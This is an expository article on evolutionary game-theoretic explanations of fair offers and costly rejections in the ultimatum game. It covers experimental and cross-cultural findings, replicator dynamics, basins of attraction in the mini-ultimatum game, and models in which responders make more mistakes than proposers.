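# Evolutionary explanations of high offers and punitive rejection in the ultimatum game

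## The ultimatum game and the behaviour to be explained

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Economists have run the game as an experiment since the late 1970s, and psychologists, anthropologists and biologists have since taken it up, because people do not play it as a simple theory of self-interest predicts. Proposers often offer close to half, and responders often reject low offers even though they would earn more by accepting.

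Rejecting low offers is harder to explain than making high ones. Someone who refuses money earns less in that encounter than someone who takes it, so we would expect people to learn to stop refusing, or natural selection to remove the habit. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how strategies spread or die out in a population according to how well they do, have proposed many explanations of how rejection can persist.

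### The rules and what self-interest implies

Suppose the sum is ten units and the proposer can divide it only in whole units. An offer is the responder's share, so a proposer who offers 3 keeps 7 if the responder accepts.

The standard prediction comes from reasoning backwards from the responder, who moves last. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, even 1 unit, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A proposer who knows this keeps the most by offering 1, so the predicted division is nine to one.

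A responder who is offered zero gets nothing whether they accept or reject. If they would accept, the proposer can offer nothing. Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2024), in *Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game*, therefore count both an offer of zero and an offer of the smallest unit as solutions when money comes in indivisible units, though the difference matters little.

Game theorists call the result of this backward reasoning a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It is a special case of a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing only their own. In the ultimatum game, any division of the money can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the responder rejects any offer below 5, and the proposer offers 5. The proposer would keep only 4 instead of 5 by offering 6, and would get nothing by offering 4, because the responder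 would reject it. The responder already accepts 5, and any other strategy would yield either the same 5 or nothing. The equal split is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for an offer of 2 or 8, and *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) states the result for a sum of any size.

Unlike the nine-to-one division, equilibria in which the proposer offers more than the smallest unit depend on the responder's threat to reject anything less. A responder who insists on 5 and is then offered 3 must give up 3 units to carry out the threat. Subgame perfection rules out threats that would not be worth carrying out, so it rules out all of these equilibria.

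Comparing the responder's strategies directly leads to the same conclusion. A responder who insists on at least 5 and one who accepts anything from 1 upwards earn the same when the offer is 5 or more. When the offer is between 1 and 4, the first earns nothing and the second earns the offer. Insisting on 5 is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that it never earns more than the alternative and sometimes earns less. It earns less only when someone makes a low offer, so the two responders do equally well in a population where everyone offers 5.

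### What people do in the laboratory

The economist Werner Güth was looking for the simplest possible bargaining model when he obtained 1,000 German marks for experiments at a 1977 workshop. In the resulting study, *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had players divide sums of between 4 and 10 marks. Proposers offered 37% on average. Seven of the 21 offered exactly half, which made the equal split the most common choice, according to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. One responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, with experienced players, the mean offer fell to 32%, slightly closer to the theoretical prediction, and only two proposers offered half. Rejections rose to five out of 21.

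An experiment with 21 pairs playing for small sums is weak evidence by itself, but later experiments gave much the same result. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The mean offer was 40.4% of the sum, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Larger sums lowered both figures, though the effect on offers was small. The rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher when responders named a minimum acceptable offer in advance instead of reacting to an actual offer.

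The 16.2% is the share of offers that responders rejected, not the smallest offer they would accept. It would be higher if more proposers made low offers, so understanding how responders behave requires looking at each level of offer separately. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* that responders in student populations reject offers of 20% about half the time. Güth and Kocher add that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%.

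Proposers' high offers are not very strange given how often responders reject low ones. With ten units to divide, an offer of 2 that is rejected half the time brings the proposer 4 units on average (half of 8). An offer of 4 that is almost never rejected brings nearly 6, and an equal split brings about 5. A proposer who cared only about money and knew how responders behave would therefore offer around 40%. This is why Güth and Kocher regard the popularity of the equal split as less troublesome for game theory than the rejections.

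Prudence probably does not fully explain proposers' offers, however. In the dictator game, which is the same game without the responder's right to refuse, the most common gift among students is nothing, yet the average gift is still usually between 20 and 30%. Some people therefore share even when their offer cannot be rejected. The balance between prudence and sharing may also differ from place to place. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later statistical comparison of 96 ultimatum-game results with 144 from dictator games, tested the hypothesis that offers in the two games are the same, and found it harder to reject in less economically developed countries. This is only suggestive, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

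### What people do elsewhere

Almost all of these players were university students, so it was unclear whether other people would play the same way. Henrich, Boyd and their colleagues took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers in 12 countries. There, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for a sum worth at least a day's wage. Mean offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Rejection rates varied at least as much, as a selection of the societies shows.

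| Society | Mean offer | Rejections, all offers | Rejections, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Shona (Zimbabwe) | 44% | 9 of 118 | 6 of 13 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

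The Aché row is weak evidence about responders, because they received hardly any low offers. Among the Machiguenga, over three quarters of offers were below 30%, and responders turned down just one. Machiguenga and Tsimane responders fit the textbook prediction fairly closely. The Au and Gnau depart from it in an unexpected way, since they refused offers above half about as often as offers below half.

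Proposers as a group did not make the smallest possible offer in any of the societies studied. For each society with at least one rejection, Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would have earned a proposer the most money, and the mean offer was higher in every case. Fear of rejection therefore does not explain all of the generosity unless proposers also disliked risk or misjudged their neighbours, both of which are possible. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation.

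Some of these comparisons rest on small samples, and responders who never received a low offer could not show how they would treat one. To address the second problem, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), visited 15 populations, some of them the same as before, and had each responder decide in advance whether to accept each possible offer, in steps of 10%. Overall, 56.5% of responders rejected an offer of 10%, but the share was below 15% in five populations and above 60% in four. In every population, rejections became rarer as offers rose from nothing to half. Differences between populations accounted for about a third of the variation in minimum acceptable offers. Age, sex, education, income, wealth and household size together accounted for only about another 7%.

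An explanation of these findings must account for more than fair offers. Punitive rejection, the refusal of a positive offer at a cost to both players, grows more common as offers shrink, but its frequency varies greatly from place to place. Responders will also typically accept less than proposers offer. Among students, about half would accept 20%, while the typical proposer offers 40% or more. In each of the Nash equilibria described above, however, the offer exactly equals the minimum acceptable offer. A model in which everyone ends up offering half and insisting on half therefore explains the offers but overstates how willing responders are to reject low ones.

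### A smaller game and an equation for change

With ten units there are eleven possible offers and eleven possible thresholds, more than are needed to see how selection works. Theorists therefore often use a mini-ultimatum game with only two offers, as Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) did in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*. In the version used here, the sum is 4. The high offer gives each player 2, and responders always accept it. The low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, but both get nothing if the responder rejects it.

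Everyone sometimes proposes and sometimes responds, so a complete strategy specifies whether to make the high or the low offer and whether to accept or reject a low one. This gives four types. Low-accept players make the low offer and accept it from others, which is the textbook solution. High-reject players make the high offer and reject the low one. High-accept players make the high offer but accept the low one. Low-reject players make the low offer but reject it from others.

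If two players meet and play twice, once in each role, the player named on the left earns the following totals.

| | against low-accept | against low-reject | against high-accept | against high-reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-accept | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Low-reject | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| High-accept | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| High-reject | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom two rows show that high-accept weakly dominates high-reject. High-accept players earn one unit more than high-reject players against anyone who makes low offers, and the same against everyone else.

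To turn payoffs into a prediction about change, theorists most often use the replicator dynamics. The idea is that a type grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less, at a rate proportional to the gap. Write *x*ᵢ for the share of the population that belongs to type *i*, *f*ᵢ for the average payoff of that type against the population as it currently stands, and *f̄* for the average payoff across the whole population. Then

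d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

In a population of 60% low-accept and 40% high-reject players who meet at random, low-accept players earn 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, high-reject players earn 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8, and the average is 3.04. The low-accept share therefore rises at a rate of 0.6 × (3.2 − 3.04) = 0.096 per unit of time. The advantage of low-accept players grows as their share rises, and the high-reject players eventually disappear. If the population instead starts with 40% low-accept players, their share falls until everyone makes high offers and would refuse low ones. The dividing line is a low-accept share of exactly one half. Each outcome has its own basin of attraction, the set of starting populations that lead to it.

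So selection can favour people who reject low offers, at least in this contest. But the contest favours them by leaving out the high-accept players, who benefit from a fair population without ever giving up a low offer to defend it. The equation also keeps any type with a share of zero at zero, so new strategies have to come from outside it, through mutation, such as a copying error or an experiment.

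### What the payoffs stand for

The same equation can describe quite different processes. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) distinguishes biological evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning, which interact but run on different timescales. They also differ in what counts as a payoff.

In genetic evolution, the payoff is an effect on the number of surviving offspring, and a type's share of the population changes because its bearers have more or fewer children who inherit it. Money won in a laboratory is not such a payoff, so the game has to stand in for a recurring situation among our ancestors, such as dividing meat, in which the amount each person received affected survival and reproduction. In cultural evolution, the payoff is whatever makes other people want to imitate someone, so a habit can spread within a generation, even if it doesn't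 increase fertility. In individual learning, which doesn't require copying, the *x*ᵢ are the probabilities that a player will use each strategy, and the payoff is whatever makes the player more inclined to repeat what worked.

It matters which of these a modeller has in mind, because a model of learning may apply to an hour's play in a laboratory, while a genetic model has to assume conditions that held for many generations. The differences between the Machiguenga and the Gnau seem more likely to be cultural. Henrich and colleagues interpret their 2006 results as consistent with models in which local learning leads different groups to different stable customs, though they also allow for genes and culture shaping each other over time.

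### Two questions about a rejection

When a responder turns down two units out of ten, there are two things to explain. The first is her motive. She may have been angry, or disliked getting less than the other player, or followed a rule about what decent people put up with, and experiments can help to tell such motives apart. The second is how people came to have that motive or habit, given what it costs them. Saying that she was angry doesn't explain why people prone to that sort of anger did not lose out to calmer people who took the money.

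Evolutionary models address the latter question by looking at behaviour because, as O'Connor explains, a creature's inner life affects its reproductive success only through what the creature does. A model may show that rejecting low offers can spread under certain conditions, but not whether anger, envy or a sense of justice produces the rejections, since anything that led to the same behaviour would do equally well. Drawing a conclusion about moral psychology from the model requires independent evidence about which motives people have.

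### The explanations on offer

Debove, Baumard and André (2016), in *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, reviewed 36 models from the previous thirty years and sorted them into six families. They found no consensus among researchers, and perhaps not even much debate. One family relies on noise, meaning mistakes and random variation in how people play. Another relies on reputation, where people learn how a responder has behaved and adjust their offers. The others rely on spite, on populations in which people deal mainly with their neighbours, on players who alternate between the two roles, or on empathy, which in these models means offering what one would accept oneself. Among later surveys, *A brief review on evolutionary game models for the emergence of fairness* (2025) adds the size of the stakes to these mechanisms, and Akdeniz and van Veelen's *Evolution and the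 ultimatum game* aims to combine existing models.

The families of explanation differ most over what a rejection achieves. In models based on reputation, the responder gives up the current offer but makes up for the loss through better offers later. In models based on spite, the responder gains only relative to the proposer, who loses more. Noise models don't require rejection to have any benefit. In these models, the willingness to reject survives because low offers are rare, so it lowers fitness too little for selection to remove it.

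## Why selection does not always remove people who reject low offers

Willingness to reject low offers reduces a responder's payoff only while proposers make such offers. Once proposers stop making them, selection no longer works against rejecters, who can therefore survive even if rejecting never benefits them.

People who reject low offers lose money while such offers are common, so their share of the population falls. But their refusals also make low offers less profitable, so proposers may learn to stop making them. If low offers disappear while rejecters are still fairly common, the population settles on high offers, and many of its members remain willing to refuse a low one. If rejecters become too rare first, low offers become profitable and take over.

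### Proposers and responders as separate populations

The process is easiest to follow when proposers and responders form two separate populations, each learning only from its own members. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson analysed the mini-ultimatum game this way in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (1995). Let *x* be the share of proposers who make the high offer and *y* the share of responders who accept the low one.

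A high offer always earns the proposer 2. A low offer earns 3 when the responder accepts it and nothing otherwise, so it earns 3*y* on average. The average for all proposers is 2*x* + 3*y*(1 − *x*), and a high offer beats this average by (1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*). Under the replicator dynamics, then,

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*)

High offers spread as long as *y* is below 2/3, which means as long as more than a third of responders refuse low offers.

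Responders all earn 2 from a high offer. From a low offer, accepters earn 1 and rejecters earn nothing, so accepters earn 1 − *x* more on average, and

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*)

Selection against people who reject low offers is weak when such offers are rare. Accepting low offers earns a player an extra 0.5 units per game when half of all offers are low, but only 0.01 units when one in a hundred is.

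A theorist deriving the subgame-perfect equilibrium can rule out a weakly dominated strategy because it might do worse than another, but selection responds only to the payoffs that players receive. If rejecters always earned less by at least some fixed amount, the ratio of rejecters to accepters would keep shrinking towards zero. In this game the ratio shrinks at the rate 1 − *x*, but that rate may fall to zero so quickly that the ratio shrinks little overall. Suppose half of responders accept low offers and only 1% of proposers still make them. By the time those offers have disappeared, the share of accepters has risen only from 50% to about 50.5%.

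### Which starting points lead to high offers

To find out which populations end with high offers, divide the first equation by the second. Time drops out, leaving

d*x*/d*y* = *x*(2 − 3*y*) / [*y*(1 − *y*)]

The fraction (2 − 3*y*)/[*y*(1 − *y*)] equals 2/*y* − 1/(1 − *y*), so

d*x*/*x* = [2/*y* − 1/(1 − *y*)] d*y*

Integrating both sides gives ln *x* = 2 ln *y* + ln(1 − *y*) + a constant. In other words, the quantity

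*x* / [*y*²(1 − *y*)]

stays the same along any path the population can take.

The share of accepters never falls, so a population that starts with *y* below 2/3 moves towards that value. On the way, *y*²(1 − *y*) rises to its maximum of 4/27, which it reaches at *y* = 2/3, and *x* rises in proportion. High offers take over if *x* reaches 1 before *y* reaches 2/3. This happens when the constant is greater than 27/4, or equivalently when the population starts with

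*x* > (27/4) *y*²(1 − *y*)

Otherwise *y* passes 2/3 while some proposers are still making low offers. Low offers then earn more than high ones, and the population ends with everyone making and accepting low offers.

The size of the basin of attraction of the high-offer states is the area above this curve, between *y* = 0 and *y* = 2/3:

∫₀^(2/3) [1 − (27/4) *y*²(1 − *y*)] d*y* = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3

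So one third of all possible starting points lead to high offers.

A population might start with half of proposers making high offers and 30% of responders accepting low ones. This puts it above the curve, which has a height of about 0.43 at *y* = 0.3. By the time 40% of responders accept low offers, 76% of offers are high. Low offers disappear when the share of responders who reject them has fallen from 70% to about 50%. A proposer who then tried a low offer would earn only about 1.5 units on average, compared with 2 for a high offer.

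If half of responders accept low offers at the start, high offers eventually disappear. The starting share of high offers is again 0.5, well below the curve's height of 0.84 at *y* = 0.5. High offers still gain at first, because half of responders refuse low ones. They peak at 59%, when two thirds of responders accept low offers, and then decline. Someone who saw only the early stages might expect both populations to end with high offers.

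### One population and four types

In many situations the same people make offers and respond to them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this case with a single population in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (Skyrms 2014, first published in 1996). He named three of the four types: low-accept players are Gamesmen, high-accept players are Easy Riders and high-reject players are Fairmen. Another of his types, the Mad Dog, makes and accepts low offers but rejects fair ones. The mini-ultimatum game excludes this type because responders there always accept the high offer. Mad Dogs can persist alongside Gamesmen, and Fairmen alongside Easy Riders, because once nobody makes the offers they would refuse, their willingness to refuse does not lower their payoff.

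The results for two populations carry over if, at the start, people who make high offers are as likely as everyone else to accept low ones. What someone earns as a proposer depends only on their offer, and what they earn as a responder depends only on how they respond. Selection therefore does not link the two habits, and *x* and *y* follow the same equations as before. A population with equal shares of the four types in the mini-ultimatum game starts at *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.5, so low-accept players take over. A population of 15% low-accept, 35% low-reject, 15% high-accept and 35% high-reject players starts at *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.3, and ends as a roughly even mixture of high-accept and high-reject players.

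Low-reject players disappear in both cases. They earn less than low-accept players whenever anyone makes low offers, and they make low offers themselves, so such offers never die out while they remain. High-reject players don't make low offers, so they can survive in a population where such offers have died out, since they then lose nothing by being willing to reject them.

Selection can favor people who reject low offers if they are also the people who make high offers. In a population of only low-accept players (who make and accept low offers) and high-reject players (who make high offers and reject low ones), the high-reject players win if they make up more than half of the population, for example 55%. The outcome changes if 55% of players still make high offers and 45% still accept low ones, but the two habits are independent. The population then has about 20% low-accept, 25% low-reject,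 25% high-accept and 30% high-reject players, and the low-accept players win. This happens because high-accept players do not deter low offers, and they earn more than high-reject players as long as some players make low offers.

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, used simulations to estimate how often a single population reaches each outcome, with a harsher low offer that left the responder only a tenth of the sum. When starting populations were random and players met at random, 71% of populations ended with only low-accept players and 29% with a mixture of high-accept and high-reject players. High-reject players took over completely only when high-accept players were absent, because nothing removes high-accept players once nobody makes low offers.

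### More than two offers

To test whether the same thing happens when proposers have more than two offers to choose from, Gale and colleagues also simulated a game with a sum of 40 units and every whole-number offer from 1 to 40. Each responder had a minimum acceptable offer, and at the start every offer and every minimum was equally common. Without noise, the population settled on an offer of 9, or 22.5% of the sum.

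Responders in this final state varied widely. Many would have accepted much less than 9, but enough of them insisted on 9 to make lower offers less profitable. A minority is enough to do this. A proposer who offers 9 keeps 31, and one who offers 8 keeps 32 if the responder accepts, so offering 8 earns less on average if more than about 3% of responders refuse it. An offer of 1 would leave the proposer 39 if accepted, so about 21% of responders must refuse it to make it a worse choice than 9, while the other 79% could accept anything.

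Nearly half of responders must refuse an offer of 1 to sustain an equal split in the same game, because a proposer who offers 20 has less to lose by trying a lower offer. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* gives this as one reason equilibria with lower offers are easier to stabilise. The paper also argues that a two-offer game is a poor substitute for the full game unless the analyst shows how the two are related. It relates them by finding a separate two-offer game within the full game for each equilibrium above the smallest offer.

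Harms (1997), in *Evolution and Ultimatum Bargaining*, simulated three versions of the ultimatum game. Weakly dominated strategies did not tend to disappear, with or without mutation. Strategies of proposing fair divisions had sizable basins of attraction, so fair division was a common outcome. In a version with five possible divisions, however, very unequal division was more common, because the largest basins belonged to strategies in which the proposer demanded close to 91% of the sum and offered about 9%.

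The largest basins did not belong to even greedier demands, probably because refusing a tiny offer costs responders very little. When an equal split competes with an offer close to zero, responders have almost no incentive to change, so the share who accept the low offer stays near its starting value while proposers adjust. The equal split then wins whenever fewer than half of responders accept the low offer at the start, which is true of half of all starting points. In the mini-ultimatum game, where the low offer is a quarter of the sum, the equal split wins from only a third of starting points.

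Harms also found that the results depended on how responders decided which demands to accept. When responders had a single threshold for accepting demands instead of a separate response to each one, the most successful demand could be much lower. In one set of trials it was 64%, which means an offer of 36%, close to what people offer in laboratories.

Thresholds probably help because a responder who refuses a moderate offer also refuses every smaller one. If all thresholds are equally common at the start, a larger offer is more likely to succeed, and a proposer initially does best by offering about half. If responders instead have a separate, random response to each offer, half of them accept any given offer, and the smallest offer earns the proposer the most. A model's predicted offer can therefore depend heavily on which strategies the modeller includes. Thresholds are the more realistic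 assumption, since rejections became rarer as offers rose towards half in every population that Henrich and colleagues studied in 2006.

### How the settled states compare with experiments

In experiments, responders are often willing to accept less than proposers offer. A population of strict equal-splitters would not show this pattern, but these models do, because a minority of rejecters can be enough to deter low offers.

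The models are less successful at explaining actual rejections. Once a population in the models has settled, nobody makes low offers, so nobody rejects them. But responders rejected about 16% of offers in the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled. Gale and colleagues accept that, in their model, rejections and widely scattered offers can occur only while players are learning. They suggest that people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where refusing an offer may protect a reputation or leave time to find a better deal.

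Two of the small-scale societies are also hard to fit to the model. Hadza proposers often made low offers, and responders refused many of them. If low offers are as common in Hadza life as they were in the experiment, rejecters regularly forgo gains, and selection against them should not have faded. Tsimane proposers offered well above the minimum, yet responders rejected no offers, not even the five low ones. Five low offers are too few to rule out that some Tsimane would refuse one, but there is no sign of the threat of rejection that sustains high offers in the model.

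### Why high offers can break down

When everyone makes high offers, responders earn the same whether or not they would reject a low one, so selection does not hold the share who would accept low offers at any particular value. Such a state is neutrally stable, meaning that after a small disturbance the population stays nearby but need not return to where it was. The state in which everyone makes and accepts low offers is more stable. Players there earn 4 units over the two roles, while a newcomer of any other type earns 3 or less, so selection removes the newcomer.

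The share of high-accept players, *a*, can therefore drift up or down without affecting anyone's payoff. A low-accept player who enters a population of high-accept and high-reject players earns 5 against high-accept players and 2 against high-reject players, for an average of 2 + 3*a*. Everyone else earns about 4, so once *a* exceeds 2/3, the newcomer does better and low offers spread. Forber and Smead point out that drift can expose a population to invasion in this way.

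Failed invasions also raise the share of responders who accept low offers. In the case of separate populations, all proposers might make high offers while half of responders are willing to accept low ones. If people who make low offers replace 1% of the proposers, they earn less than the other proposers and disappear, but in the meantime accepters gain slightly on rejecters. Selection never reverses this gain, though random drift could do so between invasions. If such invasions recur, and the population settles down after each one, the seventeenth succeeds and low offers take over.

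It therefore matters whether new strategies keep arriving. When Forber and Smead added a small, steady rate of mutation among all four types, with random meetings, the high-offer mixtures broke down and the population always ended with nearly everyone playing low-accept. In Harms's simulations, by contrast, weakly dominated strategies persisted with mutation. The two results are compatible because the simulations used different sets of strategies, and because a dominated strategy can persist without being common enough to sustain high offers. In other models, the outcome depends on whether proposers or responders make more errors.

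### What the size of a basin means

If every combination of *x* and *y* is equally likely at the start, a population in the mini-ultimatum game has a one-in-three chance of ending with high offers. A real population's chance could be very different, because some starting points may be more likely than others. About 65% of starting points where at least half of responders reject low offers lead to high offers, compared with less than 2% of those where fewer than half do.

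Gale and colleagues note that more starting points lead to high offers when proposers learn faster relative to responders. In the mini-ultimatum game, the share rises from 33% to about 42% if proposers adjust twice as fast. It approaches two thirds if they adjust very much faster, because low offers then disappear almost immediately whenever more than a third of responders refuse them.

Basin sizes also depend on which strategies are available. Skyrms studied another bargaining game, in which two players demand shares of a cake at the same time and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. He took the large basin of equal division as evidence that it was likely to have evolved. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, added a strategy that demands one third or two thirds at random. This strategy was also stable, so it competed with equal division as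 a possible outcome.

A large basin shows that an outcome doesn't require a rare combination of starting conditions, but we can't say how probable the outcome was without knowing where populations began. Gale and colleagues argue that people's habits come from everyday bargaining, in which power is usually more evenly balanced than in the ultimatum game, so people probably already make and expect fairly high offers when they start learning in the laboratory. If so, high offers are much more likely than we would estimate from basin sizes alone, but much of the explanation then depends on how people acquired those habits.

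## Learning when responders make more mistakes than proposers

So far, people who reject low offers have survived because low offers die out. But some proposers will probably keep making low offers, by mistake or to see what happens, so rejecters will keep earning less than accepters. Suppose 1% of offers in the mini-ultimatum game are always low. Selection then always favours accepters, though only slightly. If half of responders accept low offers at the start, two thirds do after about 69 units of time, and from then on low offers earn more than high ones.

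Gale and colleagues thought high-offer equilibria were worth considering only if they could survive a steady supply of every possible strategy, including low offers. The economist Reinhard Selten had used a similar idea in 1975 to defend subgame-perfect equilibria. If players occasionally make mistakes, they will sometimes have to carry out their threats, so they should only make threats that are worth carrying out. Proposers' mistakes can bring back the smallest offer, because selection removes responders who reject low offers. Responders' mistakes replace some of these rejecters, so the outcome depends on which population makes more mistakes.

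### Adding mistakes to the replicator dynamics

Let *p* be the error rate of proposers and *r* the error rate of responders. Write *x*ᵢ for the share of proposers who offer *i*, *f*ᵢ for their average payoff and *f̄* for the average payoff of all proposers. A proposer who makes a mistake ends up offering *i* with probability *θ*ᵢ. The equation for proposers is then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = (1 − *p*) *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + *p* (*θ*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)

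The first term is the replicator dynamics, slowed a little because a fraction *p* of proposers do not respond to payoffs. The second term pulls the share of each offer towards *θ*ᵢ. An offer that nobody makes has *x*ᵢ = 0, so its share grows at the rate *pθ*ᵢ and the offer cannot stay extinct.

Responders follow an equation of the same form. If *y*ⱼ is the share whose minimum acceptable offer is *j*, *g*ⱼ their average payoff, *ḡ* the average for all responders and *ψ*ⱼ the probability that a mistaken responder adopts *j*, then

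d*y*ⱼ/d*t* = (1 − *r*) *y*ⱼ (*g*ⱼ − *ḡ*) + *r* (*ψ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)

These mistakes occur when people learn a strategy, rather than when they carry it out. People bargain in many settings and cannot give full attention to all of them. When they reconsider how to play the ultimatum game, they sometimes confuse it with another game and adopt a habit that suits that one. For example, someone used to haggling might learn to refuse a first offer even though no second offer will follow.

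Gale and colleagues derive the equations from a model of imitation. From time to time, a player compares their payoff with a randomly varying aspiration level and, if the payoff falls short, copies a randomly chosen member of their own population. Players with low payoffs switch more often, and those who switch usually copy a common strategy. Together, these two effects produce the replicator dynamics. A small fraction of players create the noise by ignoring payoffs and choosing a strategy according to *θ* or *ψ*. Because the model assumes that players can see what others do, it fits the spread of customs in a society better than it fits learning in a laboratory, where people usually cannot.

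### Simulations with forty units to divide

The main simulations added these mistakes to the 40-unit game described earlier. Every strategy was again equally common at the start, and a mistake was equally likely to lead to any of them. The table gives the most common offer once the population had settled.

| Responders' error rate | Proposers' error rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
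| 10% | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

When both populations made mistakes at the same rate, proposers settled on an offer of 7, or 17.5% of the sum. They settled on 9 when responders made mistakes at least ten times as often as proposers. The offer fell to 2 or 3 when proposers made mistakes ten times as often as responders, and to 1 when they made mistakes a hundred times as often. Making all mistakes rarer hardly changed these results. With equal error rates, for example, the offer was 7 whether the rate was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

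As in the model without mistakes, almost all proposers ended up making the same offer. Responders' minimums varied but hardly ever exceeded that offer, so rejections nearly disappeared.

The result for equal error rates is less secure than the others. In related work, Binmore and Samuelson used a version of the dynamics that divides a strategy's growth by the average payoff, and equal error rates were then enough to bring the offer down to 1. When offers are tiny, responders' average payoff is tiny too, so dividing by it speeds up their learning and makes their mistakes matter less. Both versions gave an offer of 9 when responders made more mistakes than proposers, so the case for high offers depends on whether we should expect responders to be more error-prone.

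### Why responders might make more mistakes

A responder usually has less to lose from a mistake than a proposer does. Akdeniz and van Veelen give the example of dividing 10 euros. A responder who wrongly refuses 1 euro loses 1 euro. A proposer who offers 1 euro and is refused, when an offer of 2 would have been accepted, loses 8 euros. If people take more care when more is at stake, proposers should learn the game more accurately than responders do.

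Gale and colleagues built this into the model by letting the error rate in each population depend on what its members have at stake:

error rate = *αβ* / (*α* + Δ)

Here the stakes, Δ, are the difference between the highest and lowest average payoffs a player could currently get from any strategy. When Δ is zero, the error rate is *β*, its highest value. It falls as Δ rises, reaching half of *β* when Δ equals *α*.

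If *α* = 1, *β* = 0.1 and proposers offer 9, a proposer's payoff can range from about 31, for offering 9, to zero, for offering everything. The proposers' error rate is therefore about 0.1/32, or 0.3%. A responder's payoff ranges from about 9 to zero, which gives an error rate of 0.1/10, or 1%, roughly three times the proposers' rate. If offers fell to 1, the range of payoffs would be about 39 for proposers and 1 for responders, and responders would make mistakes twenty times as often as proposers. The imbalance is greatest near the subgame-perfect equilibrium, where it most helps to keep rejecters in the population.

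The simulations covered sixteen combinations of *α* and *β*, with *α* between 0.01 and 10 and *β* between 0.001 and 1. The most common offer was 9 in all sixteen. Measuring the stakes by the variance of payoffs instead of their range gave similar results.

The simulations assume, without testing it, that people pay more attention when more is at stake, which is plausible. Akdeniz and van Veelen find unequal error rates more reasonable for social learning than for genetic inheritance, because learners can make less effort to retain what they have learned when little depends on it. They also note that the idea closely resembles quantal response equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which players make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

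### How mistakes balance selection in the mini-game

The mini-ultimatum game shows how much noisier responders have to be. As before, *x* is the share of proposers who make the high offer and *y* the share of responders who accept the low one. Suppose a mistake is equally likely to lead to either strategy. When mistakes are rare, the factors 1 − *p* and 1 − *r* are close to 1, and we can leave them out:

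d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*) + *p*(½ − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*) + *r*(½ − *y*)

We want to know whether the population can come to rest with nearly all offers high. Setting the first equation to zero with *x* close to 1 gives the share of low offers that mistakes keep in circulation:

1 − *x* ≈ *p* / [2(2 − 3*y*)]

Setting the second equation to zero gives

*y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*) = *r*(*y* − ½)

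The left side is the pressure of selection towards accepting low offers. The right side is the opposing drift, as mistakes pull the share of accepters back towards one half. Substituting the first result into the second leaves

*r*/*p* = *y*(1 − *y*) / [(2 − 3*y*)(2*y* − 1)]

For *y* between 1/2 and 2/3, the right side is very large near both ends and reaches its minimum of 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8) at *y* = 2 − √2 (about 0.586). If responders make mistakes less than 5.8 times as often as proposers, no value of *y* balances the two forces, and the population ends with low offers that nearly everyone accepts. Above that ratio, two values of *y* balance them, and the smaller one is stable, so high offers can last. The low-offer state is also stable, and the population's starting point determines which of the two stable states it reaches.

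Suppose responders make mistakes ten times as often as proposers. The two solutions are then about 0.53 and 0.64. In the stable high-offer state, 53% of responders would accept a low offer, so a low offer earns the proposer about 1.6 units on average, compared with 2 for a high offer. If the share of accepters rose well above 64%, the population would move towards low offers. With an error rate of one in a thousand among proposers, about 0.12% of offers in the stable state are low, and responders reject nearly half of those, which is about one rejection in every 1,700 games.

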